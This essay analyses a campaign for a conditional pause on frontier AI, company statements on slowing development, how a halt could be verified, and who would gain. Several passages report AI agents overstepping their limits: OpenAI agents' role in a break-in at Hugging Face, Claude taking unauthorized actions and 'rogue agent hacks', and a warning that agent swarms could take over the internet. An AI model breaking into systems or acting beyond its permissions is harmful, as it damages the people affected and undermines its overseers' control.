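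Critics have also found his demand too cautious. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after the March march, argued that protests against future superintelligence with conditional demands, such as a pause if everyone else pauses, "can only rally so many people". It recommended joining forces with people worried about jobs, surveillance and children. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, feared that a movement about everything would end up dropping extinction risk. Trazzi listed the article among his reasons for the July march. He signed up groups from outside AI safety, including the National Union of Healthcare Workers, but kept his demand conditional.

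Turnout in San Francisco gives little support to the idea that the condition keeps people away. Hundreds came out for the conditional demand on a Saturday in July. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that about two dozen people went to OpenAI's office on Tuesday 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development with no condition about rivals. That rally was part of a 50-city walkout organised by the non-profit Irreplaceable. Max Blair, an organiser from Stop the AI Race, spoke there, but it was not Trazzi's event.

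The 19 November protest at Anthropic drew more than 100 people on a Thursday, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). It was not known to be Trazzi's either, and the campaign behind it, Ban RSI, did not name its organisers on the rally's page. Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives* made the fairly narrow demand that no AI more capable than today's should work on building its successor, though it said a full coordinated pause would be even better. Turnout at these protests probably depended more on the day of the week and the record-breaking share sale than on the wording of the demands.

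Hedging the demand may do more damage to how a protest sounds. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, thought the Ban RSI rally was well attended but half-hearted. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then returned to the microphone to explain that he meant only RSI. Tadepalli worried that a reporter would mistake the rally for a dispute among insiders. Trazzi's demand runs a similar risk, since "stop if the others stop" is an odd slogan for a protest about the end of the world. But the hedge attracts some people too. Robin Sloan joined the July march because the demand was so exact.

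### From company offices to City Hall

Trazzi started with company heads, but his larger goal was an "AI Pause / International Treaty ASAP". In his reply to Grace before the July march, he explained that protests could help bring this about by building a coalition, making AI a more prominent political issue through media coverage, pressing the companies for conditional statements and keeping the idea of a pause in public discussion. PauseAI also wants a treaty, which could provide the penalty for cheating that a promise between companies lacks.

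By September, company heads were asking for government help. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that Amodei had endorsed slowing the race. Trazzi's campaign pointed out that Altman had also called for government intervention and that Washington had not responded, so the campaign turned to city officials. It planned to march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall on Thursday 17 September. It called on San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city. This was the small weekday rally that Torrez covered.

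The September demand brought Trazzi closer to PauseAI in two ways. He was asking a government to act, and he had dropped the condition about rivals, since the city was to impose its pause regardless of what developers in London or Beijing did. But PauseAI says the race makes a local pause too much to expect, and this pause would cover only one city. OpenAI and Anthropic could move researchers out of the city and train their models in data centres elsewhere. If the pause held, it would stop some companies while their rivals carried on, which is close to the unilateral pause Trazzi had told Business Insider he was not asking for.

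The announcement was also vague about what the city should enforce. It used "pause" in one place and "full pacing" in another, which could mean only slowing down. The demand makes more sense as a way to force local politicians to take a position than as a plan for a halt. Trazzi now shares PauseAI's goal of a treaty and some of its interest in governments, but he has mostly used his marches to ask for things that a company head or a mayor could announce the same day.

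## What the companies have answered and whether the demand can work

By mid-September 2026, the heads of all four companies Trazzi's campaign addressed were saying that AI development should slow down, but their statements fell short of the promise he wanted. Some were wishes about what the world should do, and others were expectations about what their own company would do. Trazzi complains that "expects" is not "commits". The difference matters because a company that only expects to pause can carry on without breaking its word.

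### The answers so far

Hassabis answered first, at Davos in January, when the journalist Emily Chang asked whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. He replied, "I think so," but did not commit DeepMind to pausing. At the same meeting, Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, slowing down would be a matter between him and Hassabis, and that he was confident they could work it out. He made no commitment either, and neither man controls chip exports.

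The closest match to Trazzi's wording came on 4 June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article about automated AI research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed to check whether the other leading companies had done the same, and showed that they had. This is nearly the condition the campaign had set in March, but Anthropic only said it expected to act, and did not commit to it. It promised to help build the checking systems.

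Four days later, OpenAI took a vaguer position. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expected national and global coordination "to become more important". They wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, but they did not say what OpenAI would do if its rivals stopped. They also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals in the same post.

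In July Hassabis proposed a standards body that might one day decide when development should stop, but the proposal does not oblige DeepMind to stop anything. On 28 July, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI down. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and Pachocki, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the possible need for pacing "at some point in the future", which again expressed a wish and left the next step to the government.

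OpenAI used firmer language in September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Three days later Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised on OpenAI's behalf that "we will slow or stop" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. In one way this commitment goes further than Trazzi asks, because it does not depend on rivals. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. If it thinks they are, it can keep building more powerful models even if every other company has stopped. It could also rewrite the commitment, as Anthropic did with its own pause commitment in February.

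On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed on social media that the pace should be slower, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). A year earlier Trazzi had been fasting to get such a statement from one of them. However, Amodei asked for slower progress, not a halt, and added that "Progress will still seem fast". A company could do everything he proposed and still release more powerful models every year. His call was also a wish, though he and the other three could have acted on it themselves.

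### What OpenAI's partial pause shows

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Hugging Face's own dates, reported by Fortune (2026), and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios dated the break-in to August in an article published in September, but August was when OpenAI explained in detail what it had paused.

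OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error stage of training) for the latest models the company meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller tests. Anthropic had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company had resumed most of that training by the time it disclosed the pause on 1 September.

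Companies do sometimes stop work unilaterally, and OpenAI reported that doing so brought great cost and delays to its research. But these pauses were short and narrow. Axios reported that OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Five days later, the company revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

OpenAI also had a selfish reason to pause. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it benefits from stopping to fix the problem. But most of the benefit of an open-ended halt would go to everyone else.

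The pauses could not have set off a wider halt either. Anthropic announced its pause only when it was mostly over, so no rival could have made a promise that depended on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### Did the protests cause any of this?

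Trazzi thinks the protests helped. In his reply to Katja Grace before the July march, he gave evidence for each of the four ways he believes protest works.

The first two, building a coalition and attracting media attention, are the easiest to check. He had signed up a healthcare workers' union, and he listed coverage of the march in March in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Atlantic, as well as in Brazil and Spain. This is good evidence that the campaign reached people, but it doesn't show that any company changed its position.

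The third way is pressure on the companies. Trazzi noted that Anthropic and OpenAI published their June statements after his March protest. He believed the protest had been instrumental in OpenAI's case, for reasons he could "only keep private for now", so others cannot yet assess them.

The timing of Anthropic's statement fits his account. Marchers came to its office in March, partly because it had dropped its commitment to pause, and in June it said it would expect to pause if others did. But in February Anthropic had already described the problem as one of collective action and promised to match its rivals' safety efforts under certain conditions. The June statement follows naturally from that position. Favaro and Clark also had a more immediate reason to worry, since Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Companies have little reason to credit protesters,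 though, so Anthropic's failure to mention the march doesn't show that the march had no effect.

The fourth way is to keep the idea of a pause in public discussion until company heads have to respond. Trazzi's example is Hassabis, whom Chang asked almost exactly what the hunger strikers had been asking. This is Trazzi's best case. The strike may well be why the question came up, but it is less likely to explain the answer, because Hassabis was already warning about the race in February 2025, seven months before the strike. Still, it is useful to get a sympathetic executive to say publicly what he may already have thought, and Trazzi had asked for a public statement.

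By late summer other pressures were much stronger. OpenAI attributed its pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that Astra might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Employees, unlike marchers, can also slow a company down by leaving. An anonymous commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the employees' letter deserved credit for both companies' pauses. Amodei's essay came a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

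The protests probably did more to raise the question of a halt than to change the companies' answers. They may have influenced employees, and Trazzi reported that some DeepMind staff supported the hunger strike, but there is no public evidence that protest led anyone to sign the letter or resign.

### Would China stop?

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the usual objection in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trazzi's condition already covers China, so Bessent's prediction is a reason to doubt that the promise would ever take effect, but not a reason to refuse to make it.

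The claim that China would refuse is also only a prediction. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need leading labs in several countries, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part. The university doesn't speak for Beijing, but its analysis at least treats Chinese participation as a requirement rather than an absurdity. Finding out whether China would agree requires offering it a deal, which only Washington can do. An administration that assumes China would refuse has little reason to offer one.

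A halt would also become harder to maintain over time. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones that anyone can download, to keep getting closer to today's frontier. If the leading companies stopped, the developers behind them would catch up, and the halt would then depend on their agreement too. A halt among four companies might need the consent of ten a few years later. A lasting halt would have to bind developers before they reached the frontier, which is a job for governments.

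### How could anyone check?

Anthropic's article acknowledges that a halt would be hard to verify. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. The incentive to cheat is enormous, because whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. Countries have built ways to check on each other's weapons, but this took decades.

The obvious measure is the computing used to train a model. SB 1047, the bill in Trazzi's documentary, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to help define the models it covered. Pachocki regards growing computing power as the main source of progress in AI, which supports such a limit. But better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model with the same computing, so a fixed limit would loosen over time. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement capped training at 10²⁶ operations and algorithms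 became three times as efficient every year. After two years, a company could obey the cap and still build a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the cap was set.

Auditors could instead measure what models can do. They would record how well the best existing models perform on a set of difficult tasks and treat a clearly better score from a new model as a breach. This would catch progress from better algorithms, but only in models the auditors knew about. To find hidden models, they would still have to inspect data centres and account for chips.

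They could also measure how much of the research AI is doing, which is closest to Trazzi's main fear. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI currently calculates this number itself, but if outside auditors could check such figures, they might notice a company automating its research during a supposed halt.

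An early design for a checked halt is *Coordinated Pausing*, which GovAI published in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if one failed, its developer would pause and the others would pause related work too. They would resume once they had put adequate safety measures in place. The scheme has four versions:

1. Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
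2. Developers agree together to pause under certain conditions.
3. One auditor tests several developers' models, and they all agree to pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Trazzi's demand has the public pressure of the first version and the outside auditing of the third. The main difference is that a dangerous test result starts the pause in GovAI's scheme, while Trazzi's pause starts when the other companies are willing to stop. GovAI's pause is easier to end, because developers know what they have to fix. But it relies on tests giving clear results, and Anthropic's experience with biological knowledge suggests that they often don't. It would also start only after someone had built a dangerous model, which may be too late if that model can already do AI research.

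The scheme also raises a legal problem, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. GovAI named this as a major obstacle, and it is presumably why Anthropic now asks for a "lawful" way to coordinate. A company head who announces a conditional promise alone probably runs less legal risk than several who negotiate one together. But the details that would make the promise work, such as a shared start date and mutual audits, are the ones that most need negotiating. Governments could solve this by authorising the agreement or imposing the halt themselves.

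### "They could just stop"

Many critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown days after filing to go public, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. On this view, the company would stop if it believed its own warnings.

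One participant in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argued that Anthropic has no good reason to carry on. If making AI safe only takes a clever enough AI, whoever leads the race will manage it, since nobody wants to lose control. If it is extremely hard, everyone will fail, and it makes no difference who fails first. The argument leaves out the case Anthropic presumably has in mind, in which a careful developer would succeed and a careless one wouldn't. The discussion also covered whether Anthropic's stopping tomorrow would make a global pause more likely. It might, by proving that the company was serious, but it would also leave Anthropic with less to offer its rivals in exchange for their stopping.

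The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a test of a company's sincerity that doesn't require it to shut down its research. In a post that Willison (2026) shared, he proposed that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research but should let everyone else do so. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown himself, thought this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. His complaint is still fair, because a company that calls automated research dangerous while using its best model to speed up its own work should explain why.

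Trazzi's demand works whatever the companies' motives are. A chief executive who makes the promise as a marketing stunt has still made it, and the public can point to it when the rivals agree. Lobbying is another test of the companies' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat plans for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Lehane's post the same week listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI had supported, and admitted that the company was now backing some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. If OpenAI has changed its position, that is welcome, but a public promise would make the change harder to reverse.

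### Who would gain from a halt?

In June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous AI. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Lehane responds to such worries by saying that strict rules should apply only to the few well-funded companies at the frontier, not to start-ups.

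That answer works for safety rules, but a halt would affect competition differently. The leading companies could keep selling their existing models without paying to develop the next ones, which might make them more profitable for a while. Customers would lose the improvements that competition brings. If the halt didn't cover everyone, smaller developers could catch up and the leaders' advantage would shrink. But a lasting halt would probably have to cover everyone, for the reason given earlier, and then nobody could overtake the companies that were ahead when it began.

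Large companies could therefore profit from a halt, especially a long one. Governments could limit this by taxing the extra profits or requiring the leading companies to share access to their models on fair terms. They would have to set these rules before the halt began, since companies profiting from it would have a strong incentive to resist them later.
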